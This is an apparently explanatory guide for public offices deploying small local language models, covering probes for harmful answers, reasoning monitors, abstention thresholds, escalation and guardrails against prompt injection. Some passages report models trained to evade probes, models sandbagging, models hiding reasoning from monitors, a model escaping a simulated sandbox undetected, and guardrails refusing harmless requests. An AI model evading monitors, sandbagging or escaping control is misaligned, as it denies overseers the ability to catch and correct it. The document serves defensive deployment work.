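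The results are modest. The probe caught 52% of harmful answers with thresholds meant to trigger on at most 10% of harmless ones, and 12% with thresholds meant to trigger on at most 1%. The full intervention turned 12.6% of wrong answers into safe ones and another 12.5% into answers the judges called uncertain. It also turned 1.8% of safe answers into wrong or uncertain ones.

The intervention's value depends on how often the model errs without it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the rest are safe. At these rates, about 13 wrong answers become safe, and about 17 safe answers stop being safe. The number of clear errors probably still falls, since some of those 17 become uncertain rather than wrong. The intervention might also trigger less often on ordinary questions than on Ant Group's test cases. On a general health benchmark, it triggered on 4.7% of the questions and did not lower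 the score.

Ant Group also tested a version that intervenes for at most 64 tokens at a time. It kept nearly all the benefit and raised the average response time from 37.3 seconds to an estimated 39.2, whereas running both models throughout took 60.9 seconds. A hospital with one graphics card would still need a much smaller system, and Ant Group has published results only for the large one.

### New topics, languages and attempts to evade

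*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that probes that rely on the highest token score often flag harmless conversations because of one striking word. Requiring evidence from several parts of the text raised the detection rate for harmful conversations by 36%, at a false positive rate of 1%. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens during training to avoid the same problem. SingProbe uses the highest score when it judges a whole answer, so a poison information centre, whose files often contain the phrase "lethal dose", should test it on old cases first.

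There is less evidence about how well the probe works in different languages. Ant Group added artificial examples in several languages to its training data but reports results by benchmark, not by language. A probe relies on the main model's internal activations, so it is likely to do worse in a language the main model handles poorly. Before relying on SingProbe scores for Greek or Lithuanian texts, an office would have to label some texts in that language and test the probe on them.

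The evidence on deliberate evasion is mixed. The segment-level probe kept an AUC of 0.989, without retraining, after the researchers fine-tuned the main model to communicate in ciphers. But *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025* summarises work in which researchers trained models to evade probes when the prompt indicated which concept the probe detected. An ordinary user can't train the model this way, but someone who supplies a modified version can. A probe therefore offers little protection against a model from an untrustworthy source.

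A harder case is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does a task worse than it could. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, told two open Llama models to sandbag and tried to catch them. Deception probes worked extremely well on the 8-billion-parameter model with fairly simple tasks, while a monitor that had access only to the model's output had difficulty. The 70-billion-parameter model and more complex tasks caused problems for the probes. These results are encouraging for operators of small models, but in SingProbe's live results, the smaller model's probe did worse than the larger model's.

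### One probe for one model

A probe learns what the activations at particular positions represent in one model. The same positions represent something else in another model, so an operator that switches models needs a new probe. Ant Group offers probes for Qwen, Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss models, among others, but none for Apertus or any Mistral model. DINUM could have used one with the Gemma 4 model it was testing, but Ticino would have to train its own.

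Fine-tuning and quantisation also change the activations, though usually much less than switching models does. The cipher experiment suggests that a probe can still work after some fine-tuning, but it is a single case. A sensible precaution is to keep a few hundred labelled texts, run them through the model before and after each change, and refit the probe if its AUC has dropped. Refitting is less work than fine-tuning because it leaves the main model's weights unchanged. SingProbe works with vLLM and SGLang, two common programs for running models, but an office that uses a different program would have to write the code to connect it.

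Labelled data are the main expense for anyone starting from nothing. Ant Group combined public datasets with artificial examples and had several large models check the labels. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe did not improve with more than a quarter of their data, and that labels from an existing guard model worked about as well as their original ones. An air-gapped office could therefore have its guard label a large set of answers overnight and train a probe on them. But the probe would also learn the guard's mistakes, and may lose some of the independence that makes it worth adding.

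### Reading the written reasoning instead

An operator can also have a person or a second model read a reasoning model's written working for signs of trouble, such as a plan to skip a required check. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this method promising but imperfect in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, and warned that it may be fragile. The method needs no training data and yields evidence that an auditor can read, whereas a probe produces only a number.

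The method depends on a model writing down the reasoning that matters. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had difficulty controlling what they wrote. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about 6 minutes. The news report also said that recent models were better at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to, though they still had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words.

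Monitoring only a model's actions is not a safe substitute for reading its activations. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 without safeguards escaped without alerting a monitor of its actions in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These attempts exclude the 64% of runs in which the model refused. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to hide.

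*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, studied frontier models working as agents, so its results don't carry over directly to a 27-billion-parameter model in a town hall. Small models may be easier to monitor in this way. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing. Small models are generally worse at predicting text, so they should have to write out more of their reasoning on a hard problem. *Monitoring Monitorability* adds that a smaller model set to reason for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but takes more computing power overall.

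OpenAI found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over the text it writes. Developers of small models use both methods heavily, so small size may not limit this control much.

For an office with one graphics card, the practical obstacle to monitoring a model's written reasoning is that reasoning slows every answer and the monitor needs its own memory. If the office switches reasoning off to serve more people, the monitor has nothing to read, but a probe still works. Written reasoning is also a poor guide to the most common failure, misremembered facts. A model that misremembers a filing deadline will usually write the wrong date as confidently in its reasoning as in its answer. Reading the reasoning is more useful when the model operates other software, because the text may reveal that it is about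 to change the wrong record or is following an instruction hidden in a document.

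## Getting a model to abstain, and who takes over when it does

When a probe, or a person reading the model's written reasoning, flags a doubtful answer, the system needs an alternative to sending it. It can abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer because the answer is likely to be wrong or unsupported.

A model abstains when it lacks something it needs to answer, whereas it may refuse a harmful request, such as how to hide a poisoning, even when it could answer. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight, so a good reply would ask for it.

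### When a guess is worth making

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a scoring rule that makes abstaining worthwhile. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is between 0 and 1. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, giving it beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

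Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right exceeds $t$. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip) and 9 points at 0.9.

An operator can use the rule in reverse. If a wrong answer about eligibility does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

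The score of 0 for "I don't know" assumes that nobody else answers the question. If a person takes over, answers correctly and uses up time worth $k$ points, abstaining is worth $1-k$. With a penalty of $L$ points for a mistake, the rule becomes

$$p > 1 - \frac{k}{1+L}$$

With $L = 9$ and $k = 0.5$, the threshold rises from 90% to 95%. The cheaper it is to have a person answer, the more often the model should abstain. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces rules of this kind to Chow's 1970 work on weighing the penalty for a mistake against the penalty for rejecting a case.

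Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". This is the same rule with $t = 0$, so even a wild guess scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. A developer that trains and selects models for high scores on such tests will end up with models that guess.

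This is an argument about incentives, not an experiment, and it doesn't explain every false answer. Kalai and colleagues also show that, after its first training on text, a model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Cantonal fee schedules are arbitrary in the same way.

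Penalising wrong answers during training helps a model learn to abstain, but the size of the penalty determines how likely an answer must be to be right before the model gives it. *TIAR* (2026) shows that a common scheme, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, teaches a model to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. A benefits office that needs a 90% likelihood would have to add its own threshold.

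### How often models abstain when they should

AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others concern recent events, leave out a necessary detail or don't make clear what the user wants. Kirichenko and colleagues gave the questions to 20 models and used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether the model had abstained in each reply. Its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

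| Model | Answerable questions it got right | Unanswerable questions on which it abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (Qwen2.5 32B with reasoning training) | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 70B with reasoning training) | 81% | 46% |

Size made almost no difference, which is encouraging for operators of small models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama did about as well as a Llama fifty times larger. But every model in the table gave a definite answer to at least 29% of the questions that didn't have one. On MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details, the models hardly ever abstained.

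Reasoning training improved accuracy but made models much worse at abstaining, lowering their abstention rate by an average of 24 percentage points. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that this average covers only two pairs of models. In a different family of models, a final stage of training that rewarded correct answers lowered the rate by only 1 or 2 points, so the damage probably depends on how the models are trained. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing detail.

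These models are now old, and newer work suggests developers can fix the fault. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for reasoning briefly about whether a question contained everything needed to solve it. In several 4-billion-parameter models and one with 8 billion, abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average, reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer ordinary questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives a model 0.3 points for abstaining on an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly naming what is missing. It deducts a point for abstaining on a question the model could have solved.

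Such training is a form of fine-tuning, so an operator that tries it must retest whether the model refuses harmful requests. A system prompt (standing instructions sent to the model with every request) is easier to change. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little increase in needless abstention.

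Needless abstention is still worth measuring, because an assistant that declines a fifth of the questions it could answer will soon lose its users. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tests how models answer from retrieved documents, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 21% of the questions for which it had enough information. A far larger Qwen model did so on 12%, and Claude Sonnet 4 on 26%.

### Signals that an answer is doubtful

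The surrounding software, rather than the model, can decide when to abstain by computing a confidence score for each answer and withholding those below a threshold. A useful score ranks right answers above wrong ones, and the AUC measures how well it does this, as it did for probes.

Token probabilities are the signal for abstaining that takes the least extra computation, because the model already calculates them. A probability of 0.99 for the chosen word means that no other word came close. But a model can assign high probability to every word and still get the fact wrong. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) tested models with up to 1 billion parameters on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. In 32 of 35 combinations of model and dataset, the uncertainty over words was practically zero, whether the answer was right or wrong.

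Stated confidence is almost as easy to obtain, since the software only has to ask the model to add a number from 0 to 100 to its answer. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tried this on a laptop with eleven quantised open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The typical stated confidence was between 80 and 100 in every case, even when the model was right only a quarter of the time. The best AUC for ranking right answers above wrong ones was 0.66. Gemma 3 12B answered 89% of school science questions correctly, but its AUC was 0.51, hardly better than chance.

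An operator can rescale such confidence scores to match the model's accuracy on average, so that "95" becomes "60" if the model is right 60% of the time when it gives a score of 95. Shen proves that rescaling doesn't change which answers rank highest, so it can't make a poor score better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Training can do more. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes a 0.6-billion-parameter model that stated full confidence while failing nearly half the time. A version trained to report its confidence honestly was right 58% of the time and stated an average confidence of about 0.3, which is too low but at least warns users that it may be wrong. Large models also have this problem. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026), a test of 15 frontier models, the most accurate model was not the best at judging how likely it was to be right.

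Checking whether repeated answers agree takes more computation and usually works better. The software asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and measures how often the answers match. When asked for a deadline, a model tends to repeat the same date if it has the information and to give different dates if it doesn't. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared this signal with token probabilities on open models.

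| Task | AUC, token probabilities | AUC, agreement between ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Questions people typed into a search engine | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Multiple-choice science | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Finding names in news reports | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Extracting fields into a structured record | 0.82 | 0.73 |

Token probabilities outperformed the other methods only on structured records. An office that uses a model to copy invoice numbers into a database may therefore not need a method that uses more compute, but an office that uses one to answer citizens' questions probably does.

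Semantic entropy is a refinement that Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. It groups answers by meaning, so that "Bern" and "The capital is Bern" count as the same answer, and measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

$$H = -\sum_c q_c \log_2 q_c$$

Here $q_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. In one of Mudgal's examples, a small Qwen model answered a multiple-choice question five times, with D, A, B, D and C. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 1.92, close to the maximum of 2.32 for five answers. If it had answered D all five times, the entropy would have been 0. By itself, the probability of the word "D" had indicated complete certainty, even though the model's answers varied.

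Five repeats may work as well as ten. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, applied a simplified form of semantic entropy to Gemma 3 1B on school mathematics. The AUC was 0.79 with three answers, 0.87 with five and 0.86 with ten. In their main run it was 0.87, compared with 0.65 for token probabilities.

They also found that such a result can easily mislead. Semantic entropy looked just as good on a set of artificial arithmetic problems, but a simple formula that counted the digits and operations in the question did equally well without running any model. Before an office generates five answers to every question, it should check whether something obvious, such as the area of law or the length of the letter, already predicts the errors.

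Agreement between answers fails as a signal when a model makes the same mistake every time. Mudgal found that Gemma 3 1B gave consistent wrong answers, so the signal almost never triggered. Agreement is also hard to check in long texts. Five good translations of a letter will differ in wording, so the software would have to compare only the names, dates and amounts.

A model can also abstain based on document support, meaning whether the retrieved passages back the answer. The simplest method is to instruct the model to abstain when they don't. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested this on three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, all quantised to about 4 bits. When the passages didn't contain the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When one passage contained a plausible false answer, such as the wrong singer for a song, they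 answered 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct.

A small model can usually detect that a passage is missing, but not that a passage is wrong. Wrong passages are the greater danger for a public office, because last year's fee schedule is fluent and relevant but gives a false answer. Asking the model to reason first made little difference.

Setiawan also tried asking the model the question again without documents and abstaining if the two answers conflicted. This cut the rate from 41.6% to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers. Using a separate model to check the passages for contradictions recovered many of those answers, but failed when the main model's memory contained the same mistake as the passage. Both methods require at least one extra model run per question. Removing outdated pages from the search index takes less computation, and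 it corrects the answer instead of suppressing it.

### Setting the threshold on local questions

As with a guard model's score, the operator has to find the right threshold on its own material, in this case a few hundred real questions with known answers. It runs the model on them, records each score and notes which answers were wrong. A method called conformal risk control then picks the threshold. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced it, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) writes the formula as

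$$\hat\lambda = \inf\left\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}$$

Here $n$ is the number of local questions and $\lambda$ is a possible threshold. $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ is the share of those questions that the model would answer and get wrong at that threshold. $B$ is the largest possible loss on one question, here 1, and $\alpha$ is the highest share of wrong answers the office will accept. The formula selects the lowest threshold that meets this target, so the model answers as many questions as the target allows.

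In this setting the condition is the same as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers let through} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 500 local questions and a target of 6%, the office can lower the threshold until the model gives 29 wrong answers, since (29 + 1)/(500 + 1) is just under 6%. With 100 questions, it could allow only 5. The 1 added to the number of wrong answers is a safety margin for the next, unseen question, and it matters less as the test set grows.

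The guarantee limits the chance of a wrong answer on the next question to at most $\alpha$, averaged over all the sets of local questions the office might have collected. Any one set may happen to be too easy, so the measured error rate can exceed the target without contradicting the guarantee, as *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out. *RouteNLP* (2026) used 500 examples for each task and model and measured an error rate of 4.2% against a target of 5%, but the true rate could have been as high as 6.6%.

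The formula also counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the model abstains. The error rate among the answers users receive is higher. The original method can't control that rate directly, because it requires a loss that never rises as the threshold rises, and the error rate among answers can rise when a stricter threshold removes some correct ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to losses like this.

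Shen used a stricter test, which bounds the error rate among the questions a model answers with 95% confidence. With 200 local questions per task, only 3 of 22 combinations of model and task passed at a 20% limit, and none passed at 10%. Qwen2.5 14B failed at 10% even though it was wrong on 8.2% of the science questions, because 200 questions are too few to show with that confidence that its error rate is below 10%. An office that wants a firm guarantee of few errors has to label many more questions.

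No method can rescue a model that is wrong too often. Kotte gives the smallest share of questions on which a system must abstain if the model's error rate is $\mu$ and at most $\alpha$ of its answers may be wrong:

$$\text{abstention} \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

A model that gets 20% of questions wrong has to abstain on at least 13% of them to bring the error rate among its remaining answers down to 8%. On the trivia and search questions, the models were wrong 62% of the time on average, so reaching a 10% error rate would have meant abstaining on at least 58% of questions. An operator can calculate this minimum in a minute, before building anything.

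All these guarantees depend on new questions resembling the ones used to set the threshold. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Continuously adjusting the threshold, using feedback on the answers the system gave, did no better in those cases.

According to *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, the share of wrong answers can rise by no more than the amount by which the mix of questions has changed. Suppose a new housing benefit is introduced and makes up a tenth of all questions. The share of wrong answers could then rise by up to 10 percentage points, from a target of 6% to as much as 16%. The model might be just as confident about the new benefit as about the old ones, because its training didn't cover the change in the rules.

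Kotte found that a monitor could keep to the target in all 16 cases if it was given the right answer to every question, including those on which the system had abstained. An office won't have all those answers, but it does get them for the cases its staff take over, and it can check a random sample of the rest. This gives no guarantee, but it should reveal a change like the new benefit within days if the volume is high. Until the office has labelled some of the new questions, it is safest to send all of them to people.

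### What abstention costs in staff

Suppose a model receives 10,000 questions a day and answers 80% correctly. If it answers everything, it makes 2,000 errors. If it answers only the 70% it is most confident about, and gets 92% of those right, it makes 560 errors. The other 3,000 questions go to people. At four minutes each, that is 200 hours of work a day, or 25 people working eight hours each.

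| | Model answers everything | Model answers the surest 70% | People answer everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model | 2,000 | 560 | 0 |
| Questions for people | 0 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Hours of work a day | 0 | 200 | 667 |

Staff spend 200 hours answering the 3,000 questions on which the model abstains. If they make no mistakes, this removes 1,440 errors, at a little over eight minutes of staff time per error. The model would have answered the other 1,560 questions correctly, so staff spend 104 of the 200 hours on cases that needed no help.

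A better signal would save much of that time. The 560 errors are 8% of the model's answers, and Kotte's formula gives a minimum abstention rate of 13% for an 8% error rate. A perfect signal would therefore send about 1,300 questions to people, which is 87 hours of work. The remaining 113 hours are due to the signal being imperfect. With that much time to save, running the model five times on every question could easily be worthwhile, even if it requires a second graphics card.

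An office that can spare only ten people can't choose this threshold. Ten people can handle 1,200 questions a day, so the model must answer the other 8,800 or some people will get no reply. In practice, many offices will set the threshold by how many staff they have. They should then work out the resulting error rate and decide whether they can defend it.

### Where a hard case can go

A hosted service can pass a hard case to a frontier model, but a local system has different options. The right one depends on why the model is uncertain.

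| Route | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | A missing detail, such as a weight or a date | The user may not know it either |
| Search the operator's documents | A fact that somebody has written down | An outdated page gives a confident wrong answer |
| A larger local model | Difficult reasoning or language | It takes memory and may lack the same facts |
| A second small model | Catching mistakes that only one model makes | Models may share errors from similar training data |
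| A specialist | Judgement, unusual cases, decisions with legal effect | Staff time and queues |
| A statement that no answer is available | Questions nobody can answer | A person may give up a valid claim |

Asking the user for missing information takes the fewest resources of any option, but is easy to overlook. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) trains models to try this first. If that fails, the model should give a conditional answer ("if your income is below the limit, you qualify"), and abstain only as a last resort.

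Many of small models' failures come from missing facts, and a larger model may not fix these. Pishehvar and colleagues tested Gemma 3 models with 1 and 12 billion parameters on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things. In a trial run, both models were wrong on 72% of the questions, and the small model was never right where the large one failed. They concluded that such questions need a search rather than a bigger model. An office should therefore try a search before passing such a question to a larger model.

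On school mathematics, passing hard questions to the larger model helped. The small model got 37.2% right, the large one 48.4%, and a system that escalated 56% of questions got 52.8%. The system beat the large model because it sometimes kept the small model's right answer to a question the large model would have got wrong. Both models scored low for this test, possibly because the set-up cut answers off after 256 tokens, so a properly configured pair might gain less.

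The arrangement also cost more than it saved. Going by the number of parameters, one answer from the large model costs about as much as twelve from the small one. Ten small answers to every question, plus a large answer to 56% of them, cost the equivalent of 16.7 small answers, whereas sending everything to the large model would have cost 12. In general, with $k$ small answers per question, an escalation rate of $r$ and a large model that costs $\gamma$ times as much, escalation is cheaper only if

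$$\gamma > \frac{k}{1-r}$$

With five answers instead of ten, the cost fell to between 9.8 and 11.6, and accuracy was slightly better than the large model's. An operator whose larger model fits on its graphics card and keeps up with demand is usually better off running that model for everything. Escalation makes more sense where the larger model runs on a shared server, as with DINUM's Albert API, or is too slow to handle every request.

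In tests with smaller pairs of models, the benefit of escalating questions by confidence depended on the task. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, paired models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with models of 3 to 4 billion in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They compared escalating the half of the questions on which the small model was least confident, measured by token probabilities, with escalating a random half. Choosing by confidence gained 1.4 to 4.7 points on reading comprehension and 2.5 to 5.6 on sorting texts by topic. It brought no consistent gain on hard knowledge questions, because the small models were often confident and wrong.

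Even the gains on reading comprehension came mostly from the larger model. It scored 26 to 33 points higher than the small one, so sending it a random half of the questions would have gained about 13 to 16 points.

Hossen and colleagues also found that with a single confidence threshold, the share of questions sent to the larger model differed by up to 30 percentage points between languages. Sending the same share in each language removed the difference with little loss of overall accuracy. An office that serves several language groups should also check how often questions in each language go to its human reviewers, since otherwise one group may wait longer while another gets more unchecked answers.

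The quality of the second model matters more than its family. In Mudgal's tests, a 360-million-parameter model gained an average of 3 points when it passed uncertain questions to a larger model of the same family, and 26 points when it passed them to Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Most of these tests had 20 to 50 questions, so one question could move a result by 2 to 5 points, but chance is unlikely to explain a 23-point difference.

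A second small model of about the same quality is more useful as a check than as an expert. A deadline given by both a Qwen and a Mistral model is more likely to be right than one that a single model repeats five times, because the two models are less likely to share a mistake. If the two disagree, neither should decide the case. Pishehvar and colleagues cite work by Soiffer and colleagues that used agreement among several small models to decide when to escalate. This method matched the quality of a 70-billion-parameter model with 40% of the computing.

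An operator with only one model can give it a second try with reasoning switched on. This suits calculations and long rules with exceptions, but is much less suitable for questions with missing details, where AbstentionBench suggests that a reasoning model may invent what is missing.

These routes can reduce the number of questions people have to answer. Suppose a larger local model takes the 3,000 questions from the staffing example, answers the 1,500 it is most sure of, and gets 92% of them right. People then have 100 hours of work a day instead of 200, and the system makes 120 more errors, for a total of 680. The second model's threshold has to be set using a separate set of labelled questions that the first model abstained on, because those are harder than average.

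When a case reaches a specialist, the system should send the question, the passages it found and the reason it abstained, so the specialist doesn't have to start over. It is harder to decide whether to show the model's doubtful answer as well, because a hurried reviewer may accept it.

Some questions should end with a plain statement that the system has no answer. This is right when nobody can know the answer, such as how a court will rule next year, or when every other route has failed. In the second case, the wording matters because "I found no rule that covers your case" can sound to a citizen like "you don't qualify". The message should state that the system has made no decision, name the office that can make one, and give any deadline that is still running. An operator can write this text once, have a lawyer check it, and let the software insert it instead of having the model compose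 it.

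## Combining the checks, keeping records and staffing human oversight

An operator that has installed a guard model, a document search and a rule for abstaining must still decide what order they run in, what each can see and which can stop an answer. One example of how to connect them is SAFESHIELD, an October 2026 prototype that Zhou and colleagues built around Qwen3-4B from existing kinds of checks. They tested both the checks and the connections between them.

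### One request, four decisions

A citizen might ask a benefits office's assistant, "I earn 2,900 a month and have two children. Can I get the housing allowance?" SAFESHIELD makes four decisions about a request like this: admission, routing, evidence and release.

The software first compares each request with a list of harmless patterns and admits it immediately if one matches. Otherwise, it applies rules against known harmful wording and runs Llama Prompt Guard 2, a Meta classifier that detects jailbreaks and prompt injection. If either flags the request, the process ends. Checking the harmless patterns first prevents some false alarms, but a loosely written pattern lets attackers bypass both other checks.

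Routing decides how to handle the request. The software finds the most similar examples in a collection the office has written, and a language model uses them to classify the request, here as a question about eligibility. The office can attach instructions to each class, such as messages that suggest a risk of self-harm. In a test with 77 kinds of banking request, this method chose the right class 82.72% of the time, compared with 27.77% for Qwen3-4B given only the class definitions.

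The evidence decision depends on a search of the office's documents. If the passages on the housing allowance match the question closely enough, the model receives them; otherwise, SAFESHIELD lets the model answer from memory. A benefits office should instead have the model abstain and pass the question to a specialist, since small models are unreliable on local income limits.

Before releasing a finished answer, the software screens it for forbidden wording and harmful meaning. It also generates several more answers to see whether they agree, and uses the main model to check whether the retrieved passages support the answer. An answer written from memory skips this last check because there are no passages to compare it with.

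### What happens when a connection breaks

Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Change | What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software records rejections but doesn't enforce them | Harmful requests stopped | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Release check can't see the retrieved passages | Correct release decisions | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| No input check | Harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer | 0.25% | 6.75% |
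| No output check | Same | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Neither check | Same | 0.25% | 16.5% |

An office could end up in the first row's situation by accident if it runs a new guard silently to set the threshold and then forgets to turn on blocking.

The fall from 96.0% to 69.5% came mostly from blocking good answers that citizens should have received. Without the passages, the release check blocked 34.0% of answers instead of 5.5%, while the answers it released were about as faithful to the documents as before. An office that adds a separate output filter could cause the same problem if it doesn't pass the retrieved passages to the filter.

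Removing the output check made no difference on harmful prompts because the input check had already stopped nearly all of them. An office still needs the output check, since errors such as a wrong income limit usually come in reply to harmless questions.

The combined system also refused 10.5% of harmless prompts, seven times as many as Qwen3-4B alone. On a 600-case stress test that Zhou and colleagues compiled themselves, the system handled 83% of cases correctly, but only 70% of those that tested whether it would block an unsafe answer.

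SAFESHIELD processes each request separately, so these results don't show how it would handle a harmful request spread over several innocent-looking messages. They also don't cover tools, other main models or documents that contradict each other. In the document test, each question came with one correct passage and nine unrelated ones, so finding the right passage was much easier than telling this year's fee schedule from last year's.

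### What the open frameworks leave to the operator

An office doesn't have to write all of this software. NVIDIA's open-source library NeMo Guardrails can check the user's input, the retrieved documents, the course of the conversation, the use of tools and the model's output, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*. Red Hat offers a version for organisations that run their own servers, and its *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes how to check the tool calls of several agents at a shared gateway.

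The library leaves some important choices open. According to NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ*, no general rule determines what happens when a check crashes or times out. Some integrations let the text through and others block it, so the operator has to cause such a failure on purpose to find out which happens. With streamed answers, one setting determines whether users see each piece of text before or after it is checked. The operator must also supply user identities and a way to approve and undo policy changes.

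Guardrails AI, another open-source library, combines small checks called validators, such as one that looks for phone numbers or one that tests whether an answer has the right format. When a check fails, the operator can have the library stop with an error, correct the text, ask the model again, or log the failure and continue. Logging and continuing leads to the same unenforced rejections as in the table above. Validators run locally by default, and Guardrails AI's *Frequently asked questions* puts the usual delay at tens of milliseconds, though a validator that contains a model can take seconds on a machine without a graphics card.

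*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) observes that both frameworks mostly check single inputs and outputs, not long sequences of actions. Filters made for chat can also fail badly when used to check actions. *AgentTrust* (2026) tested NeMo's input check on an agent's commands, and the check wrongly flagged 96.2% of the safe ones, including routine requests for a project's status. The paper promotes a competing tool, but it gives a plausible reason for the result: a needless refusal does little harm in a chat, but it can stop an agent from running the routine commands it needs to do its work.

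### Limits on what an agent can do

If the benefits assistant can also change addresses and send letters, a successful prompt injection can trigger those actions as well as corrupt an answer. NVIDIA's *Security Guidelines for LLM Integrations* recommends treating a language model like a web browser under the user's complete control, and treating everything it writes as untrusted.

The agent should have only the access its task requires, a principle called least privilege. When a clerk uses the assistant, it should be able to open only the files that the clerk may open. Passwords stay in separate software that the model can't read and that allows only actions on an approved list. NVIDIA also advises against lasting changes where there is an alternative, such as a link to a pre-filled form that the user can correct before submitting. If the agent has to run code, a sandbox, which is an isolated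 environment with limited access to files and networks, contains the damage.

Even with these limits, the model still reads instructions and documents as one text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to keep them apart. All six share the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

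| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through documents |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Falsify the result for its own document |
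| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads the documents | Corrupt a value that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before it reads anything | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

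*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) applies a strict version of plan-then-execute to small models. For example, a clerk might ask the assistant to read an applicant's letter and email a summary to the housing office. The model first receives only this request and the list of tools, and it plans one email. It then reads the letter with tools that can't change anything. Before the email goes out, ordinary software checks that it was in the plan and that the recipient exactly matches one in the clerk's request.

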